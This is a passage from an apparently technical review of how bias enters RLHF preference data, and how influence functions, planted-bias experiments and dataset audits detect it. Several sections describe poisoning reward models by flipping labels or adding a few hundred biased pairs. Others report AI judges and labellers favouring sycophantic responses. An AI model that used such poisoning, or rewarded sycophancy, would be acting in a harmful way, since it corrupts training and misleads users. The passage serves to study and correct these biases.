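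Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group, in a more subjective task. In the study, 410 annotators assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence, to excerpts from community discussions. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a language model's suggested themes as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

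Annotators who saw AI suggestions often adopted them, and their label distribution differed significantly from the unaided group's. They reported more confidence in most conditions but did not work faster. They also failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators, so those checks would not have revealed the AI's influence.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to evaluate the language models, and the models' measured performance rose significantly. Reference annotators should therefore not see AI suggestions. Choosing themes resembles preference labelling more than reading emissions tables does, since several answers may be reasonable, but the effect could still be much larger or smaller when people compare two responses.

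### Stress and fatigue as a shared cause

A pipeline's records can show the instructions and suggestions annotators received, but usually not their emotional state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressing work shifts annotators' preferences, perhaps among all of a vendor's annotators at once, but nobody has tested this directly on preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

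Distress could affect preference labels in two ways. Annotators who also label violent or abusive material may carry the strain into preference work. If so, their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Alternatively, the preference prompts themselves may concern abuse or self-harm. Then any shift in annotators' choices should grow during a session as they see more of these prompts.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. They make five predictions.

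| Prediction | What a test requires |
|---|---|
| Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content | Private records of each annotator's work |
| A model's responses show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral prompts | Responses from public models |
| Models trained with different annotators and working conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Models whose annotators or conditions are known to differ |
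| On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice | Models whose annotators or conditions are known to differ |
| On ambiguous safety prompts, affected models offer support more often and refuse less | Models whose annotators or conditions are known to differ |

Their proposed audit examines models' responses, because outsiders rarely have annotators' records. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and situations on the border between emotional support and refusal. The auditor collects at least five responses to each prompt and measures features such as how early validation appears. The auditor also calculates (V + 1) / (R + 1), where V is the number of validating sentences and R is the number that redirect the user to advice or resources. A response with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores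 2.5.

A planned pilot would apply these measures to three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, saved after successive stages of training. It would check whether the measures are reliable and whether they distinguish between kinds of prompt. It could not show that stress affected human annotators, because GPT-4o provided the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that GPT-4o might have passed on the pattern, but the pilot could not identify its source.

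The predictions about models' responses are also weak evidence of cause. The audit compares the hypothesis with a simple alternative, that training makes a model equally warm on every topic. But a rubric that told calm, rested annotators to reward comforting answers to distressed users would also produce more validation on emotional prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list deliberate design among the other possible explanations, and accept that attributing the pattern to annotators' state would require direct evidence from annotators or a controlled experiment.

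They would count it against the hypothesis if labelling records showed stable preferences over time after accounting for topic, model version and rubric changes. They also suggest a controlled experiment comparing preferences under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

A developer could avoid adding stress by changing only the order of work that annotators would do anyway. One randomly chosen group would label a distressing batch, then a set of test pairs shared by both groups, then a neutral batch. The other group would label the neutral batch first and the distressing one last. Both groups would reach the test pairs after the same amount of work, so ordinary fatigue should affect both groups equally. To measure fatigue, the developer could randomly vary when annotators take breaks.

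The 15-point shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration would equal three standard errors with 200 independent labels from each group. Correlated labels would require a larger sample.

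## Experiments that alter the data and retrain the reward model

Experiments on annotators show how instructions or AI suggestions change labels, but not what a reward model learns from the changed labels. To find that out, researchers train one reward model on the original data and another on altered data, then compare them. Sometimes they add a known bias, for example by changing some labels to mark the longer response as preferred. Because they know which labels they changed, they can check whether a detection method finds them.

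### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training pair raises or lowers a model's loss on a separate validation set. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model without each pair in turn, so a dataset of 15,000 pairs would need 15,000 training runs. The influence function approximates the answer from a single trained model:

influence of pair i = −∇L_valᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓᵢ.

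Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training pair i, and L_val is the total loss on the validation set. The gradient ∇ lists how fast a loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the pair's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if the pair had slightly more weight. A positive influence means more weight on the pair would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful.

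Suppose a reward model has a single parameter w, the score it adds for each unit of length, and one response in every pair is one unit longer than the other. If the longer response wins 62% of the training pairs, training sets w to about 0.5. Now take a validation pair that the shorter response won. A training pair has an influence of +1.0 on this pair's loss if the longer response won it, and −1.65 if the shorter response did. If the longer response had won the validation pair, both signs would be reversed. Whether a training pair is harmful or helpful therefore depends on the validation set the developer chose.

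Large models have too many parameters to compute H⁻¹ exactly. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) approximated it using only products of gradients, and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. This cut the time for 100,000 pairs from 29 hours to 11.

### Planting length and sycophancy bias

Min and colleagues planted biases in a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. They used 15,000 pairs for each bias. To plant a length bias, they labelled the longer response the winner in a random fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56% of all labels. To plant sycophancy, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each response was, from 1 to 5. They flipped the label when the winning response scored lower by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of labels.

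They then trained a reward model on each altered dataset and computed influence scores. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response was preferred.

They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random flipped pair gets a higher score than a random unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The best of the other scoring methods, which flagged labels that the reward model gave a low probability, reached 0.62 and 0.59. The team also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful response. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found 5 to 26 percentage points more of the length flips and 12 to 15 points more of the sycophancy flips than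 these models did, though current AI judges might do better.

With an AUC of 0.80, a developer who wanted to find 80% of the length flips would also flag about a third of the unflipped pairs. They would have to check roughly 5,500 pairs to find 790 flips, or one in seven. For sycophancy, only about one flagged pair in sixteen would be a planted flip.

The study also lacks an obvious baseline, a rule that flags every win for the longer response. This rule would find all the length flips, because each one turned a win for the shorter response into a win for the longer one. The flips were made within a fifth of the data and changed 6.56% of all labels, so the shorter response had originally won about a third of the pairs in that fifth. If the other pairs were similar, the rule would also flag about 72% of the unflipped pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.64. Influence functions did clearly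 better, so they must have picked up more than which response was longer.

The results depended heavily on the validation set. When the team used pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.20, because the method treated the planted labels as the most helpful. With concise pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was 0.62. The size of the validation set mattered much less, and 50 well-chosen pairs were nearly enough.

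Min and colleagues also tried to repair the data by flipping the labels with the highest influence scores and retraining. In the sycophancy experiment, flipping 6.26% of labels raised accuracy on the 171 validation pairs from 56% to 72%, compared with 63% for a model trained on the original data. But accuracy on pairs where the more sycophantic response was rightly preferred fell from 74% to 68%. The repair may have removed some bias that was already in the data, as the team suggests, but it may also have created a bias against agreeable answers. The team used the same 171 pairs to choose the labels and to measure the improvement, which makes the repair look better than it was. The length results are harder to interpret because even the model trained on the original data was right on only 49% of the validation pairs overall, no better than guessing.

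The team also computed influence scores for the original labels, without planting anything. People who could not see the labels then judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. With the length validation set, they disagreed with 47 of those labels, compared with 13 in a random 100. With the sycophancy set, the figures were 55 and 33. Influence functions can therefore find doubtful labels in real data, but these results do not show that length or flattery caused the mistakes. A validation set in which the shorter response always wins will tend to give harmful scores to wrong labels that favour the longer response, whatever the annotator's reason.

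### How a few hundred pairs can create a format bias

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and deleted every pair that contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs of responses that were identical except that only the winner had bold text or a list. They tested each trained reward model on 200 pairs of the same kind.

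| Biased pairs added | Bold response preferred | List response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each percentage has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the first increase for bold text could be due to chance, but the later ones could not. Yet 0.70% of the data was at most about 500 pairs.

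The experiment's design helps explain why so few pairs were enough. The added pairs differed only in format, so the reward model could fit their labels only by changing how it scored format. No other pair in the dataset contained bold text or lists, so none counteracted this change. Ordinary data would also contain thousands of pairs in which format and quality vary together, and these could weaken the effect of a few hundred biased pairs.

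The percentages can also make a bias look larger than it is. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any response with bold text. If two responses are otherwise identical, the Bradley–Terry model translates this into a preference of only 52.5% for the one with bold text. But that response will score higher every time, so the test will show a preference of 100%. A developer should therefore also report the average difference in score.

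Even so, the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained with their biased reward models wrote more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring new responses during training than when it scored one fixed batch at the start.

A second experiment, this time starting from the full UltraFeedback pairs, tested whether deleting the affected pairs would solve the problem. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench after the team removed test pairs whose labels might reflect format.

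| Training method | Bold preferred | List preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Pairs with bold text or lists deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, with a separate format score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting the pairs removed the bias, but it also discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The team did not delete a random 57% for comparison, so the drop in accuracy may have come from having fewer pairs or from losing the kinds of question that people answer with lists.

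The last row shows an alternative that keeps all the data. The reward model gives each response two scores, one for quality and one for format, and learns to predict the label from their sum. An extra term in the training loss penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or lists. The developer can then use the quality score alone. This removed nearly all of the bias with little loss of accuracy, but the developer has to know which formats to count. The method is also unsuitable for an attribute that really makes answers better, because the penalty removes deserved credit as well.

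### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Removing bold text from a response without changing anything else is easy, but removing jargon or flattery that way is harder. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore uses a language model to write both sides of each test pair. The model first rewrites an answer to add more of an attribute, such as jargon, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions, not the original answer, so any quirks that rewriting introduces should appear in both.

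One study created about 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. Four open reward models and three AI judges then scored the same pairs.

The paper reports skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the response with more of the attribute, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of the three people. The reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases across all five attributes, and in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

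A model can be miscalibrated without having a directional bias, though. If people and a model each prefer the sycophantic response half the time, but independently of each other, they will disagree on 50% of pairs and the model will have no bias towards sycophancy. Something like this seems to have happened with the reward models, which disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs but chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people did. The AI judges were biased towards sycophancy, preferring the sycophantic response about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models also had a directional bias on jargon and vagueness.

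These preferences may come from the reward models' training data. The researchers found that when only one of two responses in that data used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models amplify such small imbalances. On the test pairs, having more of an attribute had an average correlation of +0.36 with one reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

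This is weaker evidence of amplification than it seems. A reward model that learned exactly the 54.4% preference for jargon would add only about 0.18 to the score of a jargon-laden response, but that would be enough to decide nearly every pair of otherwise equal responses. The comparison is also only correlational, because the researchers did not remove the jargon-laden winners and retrain. The preference could have come partly from the language models the reward models were built on.

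"Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" tested a correction that adds training data. GPT-4o was given training pairs in which neither response had a particular attribute, such as jargon or vagueness, and rewrote the losing response to include it. The original winner remained the preferred response. After further training on these pairs, the models favored responses with the attribute at a rate closer to people's, and the average gap fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

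| Attribute | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List structure | +4.7 points |

The added pairs always penalise the attribute, which helps when a reward model favours it too much. But the models already chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so for those two attributes the correction moved the models' choices further from people's. A developer should measure the direction of a bias before correcting it. The success with jargon also does not show where the original bias came from, because extra pairs that penalise jargon would reduce a preference for it whatever its cause.

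### Experiments that compare stages

Researchers can find out which part of a pipeline matters by changing one stage, retraining and comparing the results. Three studies have done this on a fairly large scale.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether people had reviewed the pairs | The base model | Reward model accuracy and quality of the answers it selected |
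| He and colleagues | Scoring method, prompts or response pairs, one at a time | The base model, training method and other components | The trained language model's benchmark scores |
| Liu and colleagues | The information and tools that annotators had | The annotators and the mix of tasks | Average score on reward model benchmarks |

None of these comparisons measured whether the changed stage pushed the data in a particular direction.

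Human review cut Hu and colleagues' dataset from about 54,000 pairs to 30,000. Average accuracy rose despite the smaller dataset, but the larger of their two base models did slightly worse on one of the four test sets, falling from 71.4% to 70.8%.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled more of the conditions in *AIR*. They trained the language model directly on preference pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, so their results show how data affect a language model's behaviour but only indirectly what a reward model would learn. An AI model supplied the preferences by scoring responses from 0 to 9. With the same prompts and number of pairs, scoring each response separately gave an average benchmark result of 43.5, compared with 41.5 for scoring two responses together and 40.3 for adding detailed guidelines and explanations.

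They then combined their best choices for scoring, response pairs and prompts, which raised the average from 40.4 to 45.7. They added the improvements in only one order, so the gain credited to each could change in a different order. Most of the gain came from the three benchmarks that use AI judges, where scores rose by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.9 on the two that mostly have checkable answers. Either better conversation or a style that AI judges like could explain this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4, a common judge, favoured each format they tested over responses without it.

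One experiment in *AIR* comes close to planting a directional bias. Normally, each pair contained one response from the language model being trained and one from another model, and either could win. The team then built one dataset in which the model's own response always won and another in which it always lost. The average score on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 with the normal data to 23.4 when the model's own response always won, and to 15.9 when it always lost, below the 16.9 it scored before any preference training. The team suspects that the model learned superficial differences between the two sources. A pipeline can create the same problem by accident if, for example, one model usually writes the winning responses and another the losing ones.

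Liu and colleagues tested changes to the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline only in its first round. Each round depends on the reward model from the round before, so they could not rerun the whole pipeline with a single step changed. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and added data that the same annotators had labelled in three different ways. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had guidelines written by a language model for each pair, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants.

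The team measured resistance to style bias only in finished models. On the hardest part of the RM-Bench test, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the new 8-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size and family. It is unknown which of the pipeline's many stages produced this large improvement. Running the same test after each change in the first round would have taken little extra work, since the team had already trained those reward models.

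### Correcting a biased AI labeller during training

When human labels are scarce, a developer might combine a few of them with a large number of AI labels. The AI labels reduce noise but may be biased. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, propose a way to balance the two. Each training step uses a small batch of pairs with both human and AI labels, and a large batch with AI labels only. The method combines three gradients:

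a × g_human + b × g_pool + (1 − a − b) × g_AI.

Here g_human comes from the small batch with its human labels, g_AI from the same pairs with their AI labels, and g_pool from the large batch. Let B be the size of the AI labels' bias, measured as the gap between the average gradients under AI and human labels. The combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a) × B, and b affects only the noise. Several earlier methods set a = 1, which removes the bias but leaves a minimum level of noise that more AI-labelled data cannot reduce.

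Frankel and colleagues instead choose a to minimise the total error. With a very large pool of AI labels, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of pairs in the small batch and S is the part of the variation in human-label gradients that the AI labels cannot predict. Suppose S = 1 and n = 100. If B = 0.1, then a = 0.5 and half of the bias remains. If B = 0.3, then a = 0.9 and a tenth of it remains. If B is only 0.03, then a is about 0.08 and the method leaves 92% of the bias in place.

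In practice, the method estimates these quantities during training. The team tested it with an accurate AI labeller and with one that had a planted bias. In both cases, its settings ended up close to those that gave the highest accuracy, and no setting with a = 1 did as well.

The method deliberately accepts some bias to reduce noise. That may be the wrong choice for a developer worried about length or sycophancy, because noise partly averages out over many training steps and bias does not. Such a developer may want a larger value of *a* than the formula gives. As with calibration, any bias in the human labels remains.

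### Why natural bias is harder to find

Planted bias is usually easier to detect than naturally occurring bias, partly because most of the other labels do not share it. The gradient of the loss on a pair is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label. If only a few labels favour longer responses, the model might assign a label flipped to favour the longer response a probability of 0.3, so its gradient has a weight of 0.7. If most annotators favour longer responses, the model learns the same preference and might assign that label a probability of 0.8. The weight then falls to 0.2, which makes the label's influence score much smaller. Influence functions are therefore likely to work worst when a bias is widespread.

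Natural mistakes also tend to occur on different pairs from artificial ones. Min and colleagues randomly flipped labels that favoured the shorter response, including on pairs where the longer response was plainly worse. A real annotator who likes long answers will probably choose the longer one mainly when the two are close in quality, and even careful reference annotators may disagree about the right label for those pairs.

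Researchers who plant a bias also have to name the attribute in advance, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a method can discover attributes that nobody thought of.

An influence score also does not identify the stage responsible. If the developer has kept lineage records, averaging the scores by annotator, rubric version or AI labeller can show where the harmful pairs came from. But pairs that a filter removed have no scores, because the reward model never trained on them, so the method can miss a filter that biased the data by discarding good pairs.

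Planting a known bias is still useful for testing an audit. A developer could take a copy of the pipeline and switch 3% of labels from the shorter response to the longer one just after model-assisted labelling. The stage-by-stage table should then show an extra three percentage points at that stage. If some of those points appear elsewhere, something is wrong with the snapshots or the calculation. A later filter might also enlarge or shrink the planted bias, which would show how the two stages interact.

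### Random seeds and base models

Two reward models trained on identical data can give different results. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a new scoring layer to a language model. A number called the random seed determines the layer's starting values and the order of the training pairs, and both can affect what the model learns.

The studies above give some idea of how large this variation is. Liu and colleagues found that filtering with AI labels alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, but said this could be due to randomness in training. Before their annotation experiment, they trained reward models on three similar sets of pairs and found differences of up to 0.6 points, which is more than the 0.4-point gain from the simplest kind of human labelling.

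Measures of bias may vary even more. Zhang and colleagues apparently trained two reward models on UltraFeedback after deleting all pairs with bold text or lists. One preferred bold text in 57.5% of test pairs and the other in 49.0%. If the two recipes were the same, this gap between runs is larger than the effect of planting 0.14% of bold pairs. The gap also weakens the paper's claim that a bias towards bold text survives filtering, because only the first model showed that bias.

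Repeating each run with several seeds makes the comparison more reliable. Suppose scores for the same data vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a gain of 0.8 points, like the smaller one Hu and colleagues reported, could easily be due to chance. With five seeds per dataset, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the same gain would be fairly convincing.

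Training with more seeds does not account for differences between base models, which can be much larger than differences between seeds. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same 26 million pairs from two language models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the Llama version was right 86.5% of the time and the Qwen version 70.1%. The base models had been trained differently and on different text before they saw any preference pairs, so they may already have differed in how much they favoured elaborate answers.

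A developer who compares data from before and after a stage should therefore train on both from the same base model, then repeat the comparison with a second base model. If a rubric edit raises the average score of padded copies by 0.3 with one base model and not at all with the other, the edit may still have changed the labels, but its effect on the reward model depends on the base model.

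## Audits of existing preference datasets

A developer can search a finished dataset for attributes that predict its labels, and then decide which of them are biases. This can reveal a bias that nobody thought to name, such as one against advice about sustainability, which stage-by-stage tables, error models and planted-bias experiments would all miss.

### Finding attributes nobody named

Movva and colleagues do this in three steps.

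1. **Find how the responses differ.** An embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting B's numbers from A's describes the difference between them, but not in a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, therefore learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, with about four active in each pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. If A is a bulleted list and B is a refusal, the list feature might be +2, the refusal feature −3, and nearly all the others zero.
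2. **Describe each feature.** A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is very strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model sees only this description and decides which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. **Test whether the feature predicts the label.** For each feature, they fit

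P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × x),

where z is the feature's value and x is the difference in word count. A positive β means that annotators tend to choose the response with more of the feature, beyond what length alone would predict.

They report β as A's predicted win rate when A has more of the feature minus its predicted win rate when B has more. Because they randomly swapped A and B, a β of +20 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time.

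The descriptions are approximate. On average, 20 of the 32 features in a dataset had a description that passed the test, and the mean correlation was 0.33. But they seem to capture some of what annotators care about. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

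### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets:

- Arena, the public voting site
- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons by crowdworkers
- PRISM, which has many conversations about contentious topics
- Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries
- Reddit comments, with upvotes as labels
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset
- the preference data used to train Tulu 3

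They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

They also trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset to see how much the features left unexplained. The table gives the AUC for predicting the preferred response in five of the datasets. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so the last column compares each method's improvement over 0.5.

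| Dataset | Reward model | Features only | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average is 67%. On HH-RLHF, the features miss most of what the reward model learned, so they could also miss an important bias. About half of the improvement was lost at the embedding step, before the autoencoder ran. This may be partly because the method embeds the responses without the prompt.

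Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, were common to all the datasets, but others conflicted. Jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked it.

The conflict over refusals matters most for safety. On Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there, so refusals won about 35% of the time. On HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points, so refusals won about 57% of the time. If a developer mixed equal numbers of such pairs from both datasets, refusals would win about 46% of the time, which would suggest a mild dislike of refusals that neither group of annotators showed.

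### Separating responses from labels

The first two steps don't use the labels, so they can show what a dataset is able to measure before anyone labels it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction for starting conversations, but PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. This is probably because PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values.

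A developer can use the same split to find where a change came from. Suppose that in 15% of pairs, only one response has a list, and that response wins 60% of the time. If the share of such pairs later rises to 45% and the win rate stays at 60%, response generation has changed. The reward model is now trained on three times as many comparisons that favour lists, though annotators like lists no more than before. If the share stays at 15% but the win rate rises to 70%, the labels have changed.

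The way responses are generated can also affect win rates. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For example, one user asked for help building a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The request for diverse values may well have produced such answers. Annotators were right to reject them, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. Fixing this would require generating better responses rather than retraining the annotators.

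### Relabelling Arena's refusals

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the labels on refusals affected a reward model. They took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, switched the labels so that the refusal won, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

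Changing the labels changed the reward model, so this experiment shows a causal effect. But it does not show how much of the original problem came from those 1,000 pairs, because switching a label both removes an example of an unsafe preference and adds an example of a safe one. Deleting the pairs would measure only the effect of removing the unsafe examples.

Arena's visitors vote for the answer they like and do not have to follow a safety policy, so the original labels were not necessarily mistakes.

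### Summarising preferences as written principles

In constitutional AI, a language model labels responses according to a list of written principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from the labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and suggests principles that might explain the choice. The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to many pairs, and the method keeps the principles that most often give the original label.

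The researchers tested the resulting constitution by having a language model use it to label new pairs. In one test, they reversed every label in a dataset of ordinary human preferences. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one derived from 65 pairs.

They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 response pairs. Annotators chose the response with more of a numbered-list format 62% of the time on Arena and 72% on PRISM. They chose the response that emphasised neutrality over information 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on Arena.

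The wording of a principle can mislead, however. Annotators on both datasets seemed to prefer the response that was "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" about 57% of the time. But the language model judged this principle relevant to 97% of pairs, and nearly every pair is unlikely to have contained an overly long response. The model probably picked the longer response in each pair, so the result may show only that longer responses won about 57% of the time. The list figures do not control for length either.

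Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs significantly predicted the label, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference against refusals in Arena and against sustainability in Community Alignment, and tended to find general principles, such as answering the question directly. In a regression that included both sets, 34 of their features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so each method found some things the other missed.

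### When agreement is the right answer

A discovered feature such as "agrees with the user" still needs interpretation, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how strongly responses in three datasets agreed with users and whether each user's claim was valid. Its AI grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples.

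When one response was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time on HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% on Community Alignment. The next table breaks these results down by the kind of claim. Each figure is the share of pairs the more agreeable response won minus the share it lost, with ties counted in the total.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 | +4.1 |
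| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A preference for agreement in the first row is mostly harmless and may reward correct answers. In the second row, the same preference suggests sycophancy, and only Arena shows much of it.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses. Arena and Community Alignment both work this way, so this arrangement cannot by itself explain why they differ. The way responses are generated might explain it. Arena's two responses usually come from different models, so the more agreeable response may also be the better written one, whereas Community Alignment's responses come from a single model.

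AI judges can add their own bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Rubrics that emphasised these values led to 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

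### An AI labeller that departed from its constitution

Even a rubric that forbids sycophancy may not prevent an AI labeller from rewarding it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They turned it into 329 separate criteria and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three open language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each ranked responses under the constitution's guidance and scored them on every criterion. The researchers then fitted a reward of the form

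reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

to each model's rankings. The weights show what the rankings favoured.

The grader scored sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, obtaining a new response, and checking whether the model's judgement had changed. It did not rely on praise alone, because a good poem may deserve praise.

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. All three had the same constitution, so it alone cannot explain Gemma's result. But each model also scored its own set of candidate responses on the criteria. Gemma may have favoured sycophantic responses, or it may have misjudged which responses were sycophantic. Having all three models rank the same responses, with one grader scoring the criteria, would distinguish between these explanations.

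Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it. They made the reward penalise sycophancy, used the modified reward to select training examples, and retrained the models. They asked the models to rate the same piece of writing after a user had said they liked it and after a user had said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for kinds of writing absent from the training data.

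Limiting a reward to named criteria can make biased labels harder to detect in an audit. In the second experiment, preference labels for job recommendations contained planted gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the trained language model, but the criteria-based reward largely did not, because it could measure whether a response treated men and women differently but not the direction of the stereotype. This protects the trained model, but it also means that an auditor who looked only at the reward's weights could miss the bias in the labels.

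### Inconsistent annotators: error or opinion?

An audit can also look for patterns in who gave the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* did this with PluriHarms, a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, built to study disagreement. In it, 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers measured each annotator's inconsistency within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, as

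variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance of equally many of their ratings chosen at random.

A ratio near 0 means the annotator treats prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only noise, the two halves should have similar averages.

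The researchers report changed majority verdicts for 18.6% of prompts, which may overstate the effect of removing the inconsistent annotators. In their simulated panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or about 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. The filter was also drastic, removing half of the annotators, and Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily.

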